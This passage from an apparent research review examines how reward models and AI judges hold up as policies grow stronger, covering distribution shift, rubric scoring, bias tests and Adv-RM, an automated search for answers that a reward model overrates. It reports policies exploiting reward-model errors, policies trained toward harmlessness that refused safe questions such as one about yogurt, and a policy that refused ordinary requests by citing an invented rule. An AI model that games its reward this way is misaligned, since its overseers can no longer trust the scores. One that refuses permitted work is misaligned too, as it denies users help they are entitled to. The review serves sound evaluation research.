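Anthropic's final predictor, which had trained on all the data, was 74% accurate on held-out comparisons from the original model, 70% on those from best-of-n selection and 67% on those from the online policies. Bai and colleagues conclude that better answers are harder to tell apart. The drop may be entirely because the crowdworkers' votes were noisier, in which case the predictor was no worse at recognising the better answer. The predictor may also have learned less about the online answers, which made up the smallest part of its helpfulness data. A developer could distinguish these explanations by having two people judge some of the new pairs and comparing the predictor's accuracy with the limit implied by how often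 they agree.

### Adapting without new labels

Since new human labels are expensive, some researchers have tried to adapt the predictor to new answers without them. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (2024), for example, retrains the reward model on the policy's own samples.

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning*, begin by observing that a reward model's scores bunch together as the policy changes. They sampled two answers to each of 1,000 prompts at different stages of training. The variance of the score differences fell as training progressed, and by the end most pairs had nearly equal scores. Razin and colleagues showed that such bunching slows reinforcement learning.

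Dou and colleagues try to restore the spread with the old human comparisons. For each prompt, the current policy writes $k$ answers $s_1, \dots, s_k$, and the spread of their scores is

$$J = \frac{2}{k^2}\sum_{i<j} \sigma\big(|r(x,s_i) - r(x,s_j)|\big),$$

where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. The method first moves a copy of the reward model's parameters a small step in the direction that increases $J$. It then calculates the usual preference loss for the copy on a batch of old comparisons, and uses that gradient to update the original parameters. The aim is to learn most from the old comparisons that also help to tell the new answers apart.

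People compared the resulting policies with the starting model. For helpfulness, the policy won 44% of comparisons after the first round and 69% after the third. After the fourth, it won 65%, and its losses rose from 2% to 12%. For summaries, wins peaked at 77% after the fourth round and fell to 69% after the fifth. Each evaluation used 100 prompts, so the 4-point drop in helpfulness wins could easily be due to chance, but the rise in losses is less likely to be.

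A wider spread of scores isn't necessarily more accurate, because the new answers have no labels to show which should score higher. The reward model has to infer this from the old comparisons, which may not cover what distinguishes the new answers. Closely bunched scores may also be correct, because even a perfect reward model should give similar scores to the policy's answers if training has made them more alike.

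### Which answers to label

A developer who does pay for new labels has to decide which answers to compare. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that the predictor most needs to rank the best answers correctly. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ ideally multiplies the probability of an answer with score $s$ by a factor proportional to $e^{s/\beta}$. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average quality after training is

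$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(s)\,e^{s/\beta}\,ds}{\int_0^1 e^{s/\beta}\,ds},$$

where $q(s)$ is the true quality of answers with score $s$. The exponential gives high-scoring answers by far the most weight.

Suppose true quality is also spread evenly between 0 and 1, and $\beta = 1/30$, which moves the policy about as far as best-of-30 selection. A perfect predictor gives an average quality of 0.967. The average is still 0.967 if the predictor reverses the order of the worst tenth of answers, but it falls to 0.925 if the predictor reverses the best tenth. With much stronger optimisation, the average approaches 0.90 in that second case, compared with 1 for a perfect predictor. Both flawed predictors order 99% of random pairs correctly. The calculation assumes that answers of equal quality get equal scores, so it leaves out errors such as overrating long answers.

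The policy rarely writes excellent answers, so an obvious source is a stronger model. Zhang and colleagues tested this on medical questions. They trained reward models on pairs of answers from the policy (Qwen3-8B-Base), the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, or both. GPT-4.1 chose the better answer in each pair. They then trained the policy with each reward model, and GPT-4.1 compared the trained policies' answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a more extensively trained version of the original policy. The team also evaluated the trained policies on HealthBench, which grades medical answers against criteria curated by experts.

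| Reward used in training | Win rate | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, policy's own answers | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| Reward model, Gemini's answers | 22.4% | 0.280 |
| Reward model, both | 30.7% | 0.303 |
| Rubrics written from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Rubrics refined with varied, strong answers | 34.4% | 0.351 |

Training the reward model only on the stronger model's answers produced a worse policy than training it on the policy's own answers. Training on both raised the win rate but not the HealthBench score. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the extra answers taught the reward model superficial features that GPT-4.1 prefers, without improving the medical advice.

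The evidence for mixing is weaker than it looks in the table. The mixed dataset had twice as many pairs, so some of the higher win rate may come from quantity. A difference of 4 points on 1,000 evaluation prompts is also close to the margin of error, even before counting variation between training runs. The reward models started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which belongs to a different model family from the policy. Malik and colleagues found that this mismatch can make a reward model less useful. Zhang and colleagues note that other teams have succeeded with answers from other models by using far more data, up to 20 million samples.

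A developer expecting a stronger policy shouldn't replace the current policy's answers in the reward model's training data with a stronger model's, because the reward model still has to rank the current policy's ordinary answers early in the policy's training. Training only on pairs of excellent answers may not prepare it for that. It seems safer to add the stronger answers to the existing ones and check the result with a measure independent of the labeller.

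### Rubrics for telling strong answers apart

The last two rows of the table come from the alternative that Zhang and colleagues propose. Instead of training a reward model on the strong answers, they use those answers to write a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria for one prompt with a weight from 1 to 3 for each. A smaller language model checks each criterion, and the answer's score is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

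where $w_i$ is the weight of a criterion and $v_i$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. The hope is that explicit criteria will leave out a model's style and other features that have nothing to do with quality.

An initial rubric often can't separate two strong answers. In one example, two answers correctly diagnosed a dangerous blood clot behind the eye, and both scored 18 out of 20. GPT-4.1 compared them and added a criterion that the answer should recommend urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. This and other changes gave the first answer 25 out of 27 and the second 22. The full method repeats this step several times, each time scoring a pool of answers from 16 leading models and revising the rubric based on what distinguishes the top two.

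Policies trained with the refined rubrics had the highest win rates and HealthBench scores, and they improved for longer before overoptimising. But GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates, which favours this method. The HealthBench result is more independent, although a policy trained to satisfy a checklist may have an advantage on a test also graded with a checklist.

The refined rubrics remained poor at ranking strong answers. Refinement raised their agreement with GPT-4.1 from 40% to 48% on pairs of answers from Qwen3-8B, and from 66% to 70% on pairs from the weaker base model. Ties counted as errors, so 48% isn't necessarily worse than guessing. A rubric also contains only distinctions its writer can recognise, and a future model's answers may differ in other ways.

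### Training on several models' outputs

A developer can train a predictor on several models, instead of looking for the strongest source of answers, and hope that it generalises to the next model. *Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) tested this with AI agents, which complete tasks through a series of actions. The predictor estimates whether an agent's run will succeed, based on the agent's actions and the responses from its environment. The results are about task success, as determined by the benchmarks, and not about human ratings.

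The runs came from DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-Next-80B and GPT-5-mini on benchmarks for customer service, software function calls and medical diagnosis. Accuracy here is the probability that the predictor ranks a random successful run above a random failed run of the same task. For an agent model whose runs were not in the training data, accuracy averaged 0.795 after training on runs from one other model and 0.835 after training on runs from two. For models in the training data, it was about 0.86.

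Gill and colleagues attribute the gain to the diversity of models, because adding a model added no new tasks. But each added model also meant more runs of the same tasks, and more runs from the same model might have helped too.

Predicting a stronger model's runs was not clearly harder than predicting a weaker model's. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the strongest of the three models on a customer service test. On its runs, predictors trained on one of the weaker models scored 0.768 and 0.776, and one trained on both scored 0.801, compared with 0.827 after training on DeepSeek's own runs. Across all pairs of models, predictors moved to a stronger model scored an average of about 0.06 lower than predictors trained on that model's runs, and those moved to a weaker model scored about 0.07 lower. Le and colleagues' results on older and newer preference datasets were also similar in both directions.

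The method still needs some labeled runs of each new task. In these tests, the predictor received four successful and four failed runs of each task, then judged whether other runs were more like the successes or the failures. Even when trained on more models, it did no better than an untrained version on benchmarks missing from its training data, and sometimes did worse. The case for collecting data from many models is therefore strongest when the next model will do the kinds of tasks already in that data.

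### A missing test of successive models

The most direct evidence would come from testing the same unchanged predictor against new human labels on the outputs of each successive generation of models. A limited search of arXiv, a public archive of research papers, found no such study. The comparison of preference datasets from 2022 to 2024 comes close, but the prompts and the labelling changed along with the models.

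Bai and colleagues compared a predictor's scores with new human votes at several stages of one policy's training. Crowdworkers talked with different versions of the policy, and the team converted their choices into Elo ratings. The predictor greatly overestimated the policy's improvement, even though the team had just trained it on the online data.

Part of the error arose because the predictor's forecasts used single replies to existing conversations, while the crowdworkers' choices shaped whole conversations. When the team applied the predictor to the crowdworkers' actual conversations, the overestimate shrank considerably but did not disappear. Counting only which reply the predictor preferred, instead of averaging its scores, made little difference, so exaggerated score gaps don't fully explain the remaining error. But these versions came from a single policy trained against this predictor,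 so the result is mainly evidence about optimisation.

Developers who regularly retrain their predictors could run the missing test with little extra work. Before training on each new batch of human comparisons, they would record how often the old predictor agrees with the human choices. They would also keep one early predictor and test it on every later batch. About 1,400 pairs per model generation would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 70% to 65%. The pairs should be a random sample, including those with weak preferences, and two people should judge some of them so that noisier human judgments aren't mistaken for a worse predictor.

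## Adversarial tests of reward models

Adversarial tests look for a reward model's errors directly, so a developer can run them before a stronger policy exists. A tester can measure how much the reward model depends on irrelevant features by rewriting answers in ways that shouldn't affect which is better, then checking whether their ranking changes. A tester can also use an automated search to look for poor answers that get high scores. Rescoring a policy's outputs with a second reward model can show how much of the policy's apparent quality depends on the reward model that trained it.

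### Rewrites that should not change the ranking

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applies 28 kinds of rewrite to answer pairs from the first RewardBench. Some add harmless clutter, such as extra quotation marks. Others imitate ordinary noise, such as typos, paraphrases and text translated into Spanish and back. The rest target particular subjects, for example by shortening variable names in code. Most rewrites change both answers in a pair, so even if an answer with added quotation marks deserves a slightly lower score, the better answer should still score higher.

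The team tested ten of the highest-ranked public reward models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Accuracy fell substantially across models and kinds of rewrite, in many cases to below chance. Larger models and generative judges were no more robust than the others. The scalar model with the highest accuracy on the original pairs lost its lead on 18 of the 28 rewrites.

RewardBench's mathematics pairs have a flaw in that the correct answer always presents its result in one format and the wrong answer in another. When researchers swapped the formats, the accuracy of some reward models fell from over 95% to as low as 73%. A stronger model that formats its answers differently could cause a similar drop, even if its mathematics was easy to check.

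A fall in accuracy can understate how often the ranking changes. If a rewrite changes the ranking from right to wrong in a share $a$ of all pairs and from wrong to right in a share $b$, accuracy falls by $a - b$, but the ranking changes in $a + b$ of the pairs. A fall of 22 points therefore means that the ranking changed in at least 22% of pairs.

Some of the rewrites are more extreme than anything a normal user or policy would produce. One puts the correct answer in the prompt and tells the reader to ignore it, and another labels correct code as bad. A language model wrote the paraphrases, so a few may have changed the meaning. But the team designed all the rewrites by hand without targeting any particular reward model, and it expects targeted rewrites to reduce accuracy more.

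### Biases in current reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models for known biases, including the model that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. To test for length bias, they compared three answers to each school mathematics problem: a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length and a correct answer padded to nearly three times that length. An old reward model favoured the padded answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove this bias, sometimes preferred the short wrong answer to the padded correct one.

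All five also gave higher scores to confident wording. They scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it expressed doubt. When the correct answer was the one that expressed doubt, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

To test for sycophancy, the team kept only the questions that a reward model answered correctly on its own, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The older reward model favored the wrong suggestion 63% of the time. The newer ones did so between 24% and 58% of the time, with the leaderboard's top model at 31%.

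For each of ten language models, the team measured how much more probable an answer was under that model than under the others. The correlation between this relative probability and the reward models' scores was usually about 0.1, but it was 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. This is the result most relevant to new policies, because their scores might rise or fall partly because their style resembles a familiar model's. The test didn't hold quality constant, though, so some of the correlation may arise because certain models write better answers.

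Fein and colleagues could remove the simpler biases without retraining. They took the reward model's internal states for hedged and direct versions of the same answers, and calculated the average difference between them, scaled to length 1. Call this direction $p$. The score is a weighted sum of the internal state $h$, with weights $w$, so subtracting a share $\alpha$ of the component along $p$ gives

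$$r' = r - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)(w \cdot p).$$

If $w \cdot p$ is negative, hedging was lowering the score, and the correction adds the lost points back. The same method reduced length bias and, for some models, the tendency to favour options because of their position in a list. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by less than a point.

This correction also removes any useful information that lies along $p$. The team measured the correlation between the confidence level a reward model favoured for an answer and whether the model had picked the right answer. With $\alpha = 1$, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 for one reward model but fell from 0.35 to 0.13 for another. For sycophancy, the method could not reduce agreement with mistaken users without drawbacks such as reducing agreement with users who were right. The team considers sensitivity to a model's style similarly hard to remove.

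*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) adds paragraph breaks and exclamation marks to the list of biases, and *RewardExplainer* (2026) adds prestigious-sounding language and numerical statements of uncertainty. According to *BiasReducer* (2026), the biases that matter most depend on the data the reward model scores. Its method therefore chooses a new correction for each dataset, and it raised accuracy on three benchmarks by an average of 7 to 18 points. A correction chosen for an old policy's outputs may thus miss the biases that matter in a new policy's outputs.

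### Searching for overrated answers

Tests for known biases find only the errors someone thought to look for. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes Adv-RM, a method developed at Nvidia that automates the search. It uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write answers that a target reward model overrates.

The search has no access to true quality, so it uses a second reward model as a rough substitute. With $r_1$ the target's score and $r_2$ the second model's, both on a common scale, it maximises

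$$r_1 - \lambda r_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad r_1 > T,$$

where $T$ is the target's average score for the starting policy's answers to the same prompt. The weight $\lambda$ is well above 1, because otherwise the search might settle for answers that both models like. Suppose one answer scores 6 with the target and 2 with the second model, and another scores 1 and −2. With $\lambda = 1$, the first answer wins by 4 to 3. With $\lambda = 10$, the second wins by 21 to −14, and it is much more likely to be a bad answer that the target has overrated.

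The team first tried the search on a small reward model, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold evaluator. An attack counted as successful only if the small model scored an answer above average and the gold evaluator scored it more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. Adv-RM, allowed four attempts per prompt, succeeded on all 128 test prompts. Two older attack methods, which swap synonyms or change a text's style, never succeeded.

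The team then attacked three large public reward models and asked people and two language models to judge the results. Here an attack succeeded if it produced a pair of answers in which the attacked reward model scored one higher and the judge preferred the other. For comparison, the last column shows the success rate of an ordinary policy trained for three times the number of steps that gave the best results.

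| Target | Adv-RM, judged by people | By DeepSeek-R1 | By Llama 405B | Overtrained policy, judged by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% |

The people judged about 50 pairs per method, so their percentages are approximate. The answers that fooled the reward models were obviously bad, with repetitive, partly meaningless or badly punctuated text. Each reward model had a different weakness, and answers that fooled one seldom fooled the others.

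If Llama 405B had been the only judge, the 70-billion-parameter target would have seemed to withstand three quarters of the attacks, but people thought it failed 83% of the time. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the attacks can also fool language models used as judges. The judge and the target are both Llama models, so they may share some errors.

Adv-RM also can't find errors that its two reward models share. An answer that both overrate has a high $r_2$, so the search avoids it.

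### Rescoring with a held-out reward model

Rescoring needs no search because it uses answers that a policy already writes. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) trained policies that users can steer between harmlessness and helpfulness, then rescored the policies' answers with reward models not used in training.

When set to favour harmlessness, the policies refused safe questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The harmlessness reward model used in training gave these refusals positive scores, while the held-out one gave them negative scores. The problem affected every training method the team compared. It did not occur on a second dataset, where the questions were harmful and refusing was correct.

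The reward model used in training had learned from Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, in which harmless questions were probably rare because crowdworkers were trying to provoke harmful replies. If so, a held-out test from the same source would have contained few cases like the yogurt question.

A disagreement between two reward models doesn't show which is wrong. Here the answer is clear because the question is obviously harmless. On a difficult proof, a developer would need another way to tell which model is wrong. Agreement is even weaker evidence, especially if the two reward models share training data or started from the same pretrained model, as Eisenstein and colleagues found.

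### What a successful search shows

A single confirmed failure proves that the reward model can give a bad answer a high score, however accurate the model is on average.

Adv-RM's success rate does not measure how often a reward model fails in use. In the first experiment, Adv-RM succeeded on every prompt, meaning that at least one of its four attempts at each prompt worked. A policy might write answers like the successful ones very rarely or never.

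As with best-of-n, a rare failure matters more the harder the developer optimises. Suppose a bad answer has a probability of one in a billion, and its score is 1 higher than that of every other answer. Ideal reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ multiplies the bad answer's odds by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, its probability rises to about 0.002%, which few users would notice, but with $\beta = 0.05$ it rises to 33%.

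A real training run falls short of this ideal because it can only reinforce answers that the policy generates. A one-in-a-billion answer has a 0.1% chance of appearing in a million samples. Training may still reach it through a series of intermediate answers, each with a slightly higher score than the last. A more capable policy may also be more likely to generate it from the start.

### What an unsuccessful search shows

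Suppose a tester draws 10,000 independent answers from some search method and finds no failures. With 95% confidence, fewer than about 0.03% of the answers that this method produces are failures. To say anything about a policy, the tester also needs to know how the policy's answers differ from the method's. If no answer is more than $M$ times as likely under the policy, then

$$\text{failure rate of the policy} \le M \times \text{failure rate of the search method}.$$

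The policy's failure rate could be as high as 3% if $M = 100$, and the test does not rule out any failure rate if $M = 10{,}000$. No finite $M$ exists if the policy can write answers that the search method never would, which is likely when the policy is more capable than the model doing the searching. The calculation also assumes that the tester recognises every failure.

In Bukharin and colleagues' tests, finding a reward model's failures depended heavily on the search method. The two older attacks found no serious failures in a reward model that Adv-RM could fool on every prompt. Adv-RM's design also mattered. Its success rate on the training prompts was 93% by the strict standard, but a version without the minimum score $T$ never succeeded.

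Adv-RM used a model with 8 billion parameters to generate its attacks. If a model of that size finds no successful attacks, a developer learns little about what a much stronger policy might find during a long training run.

### Retraining on the failures

After finding overrated answers, Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of them to the training data, each paired with an ordinary answer labelled as better. They then trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked it the same way. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Adding more than about 1,000 overrated answers made the resulting policies worse, possibly because the answers were too similar to one another.

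The team did not try a different adversarial search on the retrained reward model, so the result shows only that it resists Adv-RM. But ordinary policy training also searches for high-scoring answers, and retraining did help there. Policies trained with the new reward model stayed better than their starting point for two to three times as many steps as policies trained with a conventional one. In a simulation with a gold evaluator, the best quality the policies reached rose only slightly. Retraining therefore mainly delayed or reduced overoptimisation, and it took about three times as much computing as ordinary RLHF.

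Adv-RM labels answers by assuming that an answer is bad if the target reward model scores it highly and the second reward model scores it very poorly. People did not confirm this for about a fifth of the attacks on the two Nemotron models. The assumption might be less reliable with a stronger policy, because the second reward model may give a low score to a good answer that is unlike anything in its training data. Retraining would then teach the new reward model to reject such answers.

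Wu and colleagues tested whether robustness to one kind of change carries over to others. They trained a reward model on answers $y$ with human ratings $s$ and added a penalty for scoring a paraphrase $\tilde{y}$ differently:

$$\big(r(x,y) - s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde{y})\big)^2.$$

They then compared its accuracy with that of a standard reward model on the original RewardBench pairs and on the rewritten ones.

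| Subset | Original, standard | Original, with penalty | Rewritten, standard | Rewritten, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Harder chat | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

The penalty improved accuracy on rewritten pairs in every subset except safety, although most of the rewrites were not paraphrases. Wu and colleagues emphasise that on harder chat it roughly halved the drop in accuracy from original to rewritten pairs, from 16.6 points to 8.7. More than half of that reduction came from lower accuracy on the original pairs. Some of the lost accuracy may have come from quirks of the benchmark, such as the answer formats, and losing that part does no harm.

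Wu and colleagues also used each reward model to pick the best of 64 answers, and to fine-tune a policy on those picks. A language model judge favoured the results from the more robust reward model, which won up to 59% of comparisons, depending on the setting. The evidence that retraining transfers is encouraging but limited to fixed rewrites, as they did not run a search aimed at the new reward model.

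*RewardExplainer* tried a similar approach using subtler flaws. It used GPT-4o to add one of the biases the paper had identified to the rejected answer in each pair, without changing the answer's substance, and trained reward models on the results. All three reward models improved on two bias benchmarks and largely kept their general accuracy.

### Whether real policies write such answers

Defenders of reward models can reply that adversarial answers are irrelevant because no real policy would write them. A model trained to fool a reward model may produce gibberish, but training for helpfulness starts from a model that gives sensible answers, and the KL penalty keeps it close to them.

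Bukharin and colleagues' comparison with overtrained policies partly supports this reply. In the experiment with a gold evaluator, the overtrained policy produced a serious failure on only 1.3% of the test prompts, compared with 100% for Adv-RM. The overtrained policy's answers were often good, with minor faults such as too much formatting. In the experiments with large reward models, people disagreed with the target model on 18% to 24% of the overtrained policies' pairs, which is roughly the error rate of a reward model that is right about 80% of the time on ordinary pairs.

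Training reward models on Adv-RM's adversarial answers made ordinary policy training more stable, so the errors that Adv-RM finds seem to overlap with those that policies exploit, even if the resulting text looks different. Some of the benefit could also come from showing the reward model more bad answers. A simpler method, which adds answers taken from unrelated prompts, also performed well, although policy training was clearly more stable with Adv-RM.

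Ordinary training, which is not designed to find errors in the reward model, sometimes produces strange answers that score well. It produced the policies that refused to discuss yogurt and Liu and colleagues' policy that refused ordinary requests by citing an invented rule.

The reply is also less convincing for rewrites and biases than for gibberish, because real policies write long answers, hedge, agree with users and vary their formatting. A stronger model could gain or lose points for any of these traits even if no one had optimised it against the reward model.

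## Judging a model that is better than the judge

Developers often use an existing judge to evaluate a new model that wasn't trained against it. Suppose the judge is a language model that answers 80% of questions correctly and grades other models by whether their answers match its own. A new model answers 90% correctly. If the two make errors independently and never give the same wrong answer, they agree only when both are right. The new model therefore scores 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, while a copy of the judge scores 100%.

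This judge underrates all independent models by the same fraction, so it still ranks them correctly. But a judge weaker than the models it scores can also reverse their ranking. Suppose each question has only two possible answers, and the models get right everything the judge gets right, plus some of the rest. A model that is 85% accurate disagrees with the judge only on the 5% of questions that it gets right and the judge gets wrong, so it scores 95%. A model that is 90% accurate scores 90%, and a perfect one scores 80%.

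Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that this reversal always happens with such models. They also found a milder distortion with real models. They used Llama 3 70B to mark ten leading models' answers to MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test on which Llama 3 70B is itself 79% accurate. The resulting ranking differed considerably from the true one.

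The judge's agreement with the truth does not show how serious the distortion is, because the distortion comes from errors that favour some models over others. A judge that agrees with the truth 95% of the time could overrate one model by 5 points and underrate another by 5, so its ranking of two models is certain to be right only if they are more than 10 points apart. But a simulated judge that was right only 60% of the time and made its errors at random ranked the models on MMLU almost perfectly.

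### Correcting the judge with a few trusted labels

A developer can estimate the judge's bias towards a particular model by checking a small sample of that model's answers. Let $s$ be 1 if an answer is right and 0 otherwise, and let $\tilde{s}$ be the judge's verdict on it. With $N$ answers that only the judge has marked and $n$ that also have trusted labels, the estimate of the model's accuracy is

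$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde{s}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(s_j - \tilde{s}_j\big).$$

The first term is the judge's average score, and the second is the average correction on the labelled answers. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. In the opening example, the judge might pass 72% of 10,000 answers. If it wrongly fails 36 of 200 other labelled answers and passes no wrong ones, the correction is 18 percentage points and the estimate is 90%.

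On average the estimate is exactly right, however biased the judge is. Its variance is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde{s})}{N} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(s-\tilde{s})}{n}.$$

Judge scores are easy to collect, so $N$ can be large enough to make the first term negligible. The second term depends on the number of trusted labels and on how much the judge's errors vary. In the example, $s - \tilde{s}$ is 1 for 18% of answers and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 0.148. The variance of $s$ is only 0.09, so the developer would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the judge and averaging the 200 labels.

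The remedy is to give the judge less weight. The developer multiplies every $\tilde{s}$ in the formula by a number $\lambda$, which keeps the estimate unbiased. With large $N$, the variance becomes $\mathrm{Var}(s - \lambda\tilde{s})/n$. This is a regression problem, and the best choice is $\lambda = \mathrm{Cov}(s,\tilde{s})/\mathrm{Var}(\tilde{s})$, which leaves a variance of

$$\frac{(1-\rho^2)\,\mathrm{Var}(s)}{n},$$

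where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. The judge therefore makes each trusted label worth $1/(1-\rho^2)$ labels. In the example, $\lambda$ is 0.36, $\rho^2$ is 0.29 and each label is worth 1.4.

| Method, with 200 labels | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Labels alone | 2.1 points |
| Judge with full correction | 2.7 points |
| Judge with weighted correction | 1.8 points |

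A correlation of 0.7 roughly halves the number of labels needed, but a tenfold reduction requires a correlation of about 0.95. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can do better if it treats the judge as a black box and draws its examples at random.

The same formula applies to a preference predictor that compares two models, where $s$ indicates whether people preferred the first model's answer. If the two models are evenly matched, and the predictor agrees with a share $a$ of the votes and its errors favor each model equally often, then $\rho = 2a - 1$. With a predictor that agrees with 75% of votes, 1,000 votes are as informative as 1,333 would be without it. To reduce the number of votes needed to a tenth, the predictor would have to agree with about 97% of them.

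The correction gives an unbiased estimate of whatever the trusted labels measure, so if hurried raters supply the labels, it estimates what hurried raters think. The correction also applies only to the average, so it doesn't help a reward model tell which of two answers is better.

### Why a weaker judge saves at most half the labels

Dorner and colleagues' main theorem shows that if a judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right, then $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5. Such a judge can therefore at most double the value of the labels. They prove the theorem by maximizing $\rho^2$ over all possible patterns of judge error, but there is a shorter argument.

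Let $m$ be the share of the model's answers that are wrong, and let $a$ be the judge's agreement with the truth. Someone who sees only the judge's verdict and has to guess whether an answer is right can follow one of four rules:

- accept the verdict, which is wrong with probability $1-a$
- reverse the verdict, which is wrong with probability $a$
- call every answer right, which is wrong with probability $m$
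- call every answer wrong, which is wrong with probability $1-m$.

If $a$ is at least 0.5 and no higher than the model's accuracy $1-m$, the guesser can do no better than to ignore the judge and call every answer right, which gives an error rate of $m$.

Now let $r$ be the probability that an answer is right, given the judge's verdict on it. The variance that remains in $s$ is $r(1-r)$, and the best guess is wrong with a probability equal to the smaller of $r$ and $1-r$. The larger of the two is at least 0.5, so the remaining variance is at least half the chance of a wrong guess. Averaged over the judge's verdicts, it is at least $m/2$. The variance was $m(1-m)$ before the verdict, so the share that remains is

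$$1-\rho^2 \ge \frac{m/2}{m(1-m)} = \frac{1}{2(1-m)} \ge \frac{1}{2}.$$

Each label used with the judge is therefore worth at most $2(1-m)$ labels used alone, where $m$ is the model's error rate. For a 90% accurate model, the limit is 1.8, and the judge in the example achieves 1.4.

The judge's agreement rate is a poor guide to how close it comes to this limit. In the example, the judge agrees with the truth 82% of the time, since it correctly passes 72% of answers and correctly fails 10%. A judge that passed a random 90% of answers without reading them would also agree with the truth 82% of the time. It would be unbiased, but it would save no labels because its correlation with the truth would be zero.

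The theorem's main assumption is that judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. If judging is much easier, an older model could judge answers correctly more often than the new model answers correctly, and the limit of two no longer applies. In an extension that also covers judges that give probabilities, Dorner and colleagues show that the limit rises to four if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model. This extension applies only to prediction-powered inference, not to every unbiased method.

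### Savings in practice

Measured savings are usually below the limit. On MMLU, adding the judge's scores less than doubled the value of the labels for nearly every combination of judge and model, and the gain was often much smaller. The exceptions were leading models judging the far weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, a set of chat prompts with expert comparisons, GPT-4 as a judge came close to doubling the value of the labels for some models but never did. These figures assume an unlimited supply of judge scores, so a real evaluation would save slightly less. In the earlier work that Dorner and colleagues review, the gain rarely exceeded 50%.

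They also tried two refinements. The first, using the probability that a judge gives to each answer instead of a plain verdict, helped consistently. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, the value of labels slightly more than doubled for a model about 5% less accurate than the judge, but less than doubled for the stronger Claude 3.5. The second was to correct the judge separately within each of MMLU's 57 subjects, which could help if a judge that is weaker overall is stronger in some subjects. But when GPT-4 judged two stronger models, the value of labels did not double in any subject.

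Halving the number of expert labels needed is still useful when each one takes hours of work. But a developer who needs 1,000 labels to evaluate a new model without a judge will need at least 500 with one, no matter how many answers the judge marks.

### Picking the better model and picking the right answer

Evidence from mathematics looks more favourable to judges at first. Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *From Calculation to Adjudication*, gave judges pairs of worked solutions from different models and asked whether both, neither or only one was correct. The problems ranged from school arithmetic to competition mathematics. The large judges consistently chose the more accurate model's answers more often than the other model's. Judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters did so for over 90% of model pairs.

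The judges were much less reliable on individual questions. When exactly one answer was correct, the two best judges identified it 66% to 80% of the time, depending on the dataset. Their accuracy sometimes approached 100% when the more accurate model had written the correct answer, but was often below 20% when the less accurate model had written it.

A bias towards the better model makes it easier for a judge to rank models. Suppose models A and B are both right on 50% of questions, only A is right on 30%, and only B is right on 10%, so A's accuracy is 80% and B's is 60%. A judge that always picks A's answer ranks the models correctly, and it is right on three quarters of the questions where only one model is. But it misses every question that only B gets right. Keeping the answers it picks gives 80% accuracy, the same as using A alone, while a perfect judge would reach 90%.

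On average, the answers the judges chose were only slightly more accurate than the better model's own answers, by 0.3 points when Llama 3.1 70B was the judge and 0.9 points when Qwen 2.5 14B was. Having the judge solve the problem itself, then taking a majority vote of its answer and the two it was judging, worked at least as well on average.

Stephan and colleagues suspect that the judges respond partly to stronger models' writing style. Simple classifiers that saw only word frequencies or part-of-speech sequences predicted 70% to 75% of the judges' decisions. If so, a judge should recognise a new model as better only if its style resembles the one the judge already associates with good answers. A weaker model that learned that style might get the same advantage.

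The results also conflict less with the distorted MMLU ranking than they seem to. The models in the mathematics study ranged from a few billion parameters to 72 billion, so many pairs were far apart in ability, while the ten leading models on MMLU were close in ability. The mathematics judges read each model's reasoning instead of comparing final answers with their own. They were also typically stronger than the models they judged, so the study is limited evidence about weaker judges.

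A judge that favours the better of two models can help a developer choose between them. But a reward model used in training has to compare answers from a single policy, so a preference for one model over another doesn't help it rank those answers.

### Small reward models on hard questions

In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tested judges where that preference can't help. They had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times and kept the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others. They then paired a right answer with a wrong one from the same model, which also limits differences in style. The 350 pairs cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding.

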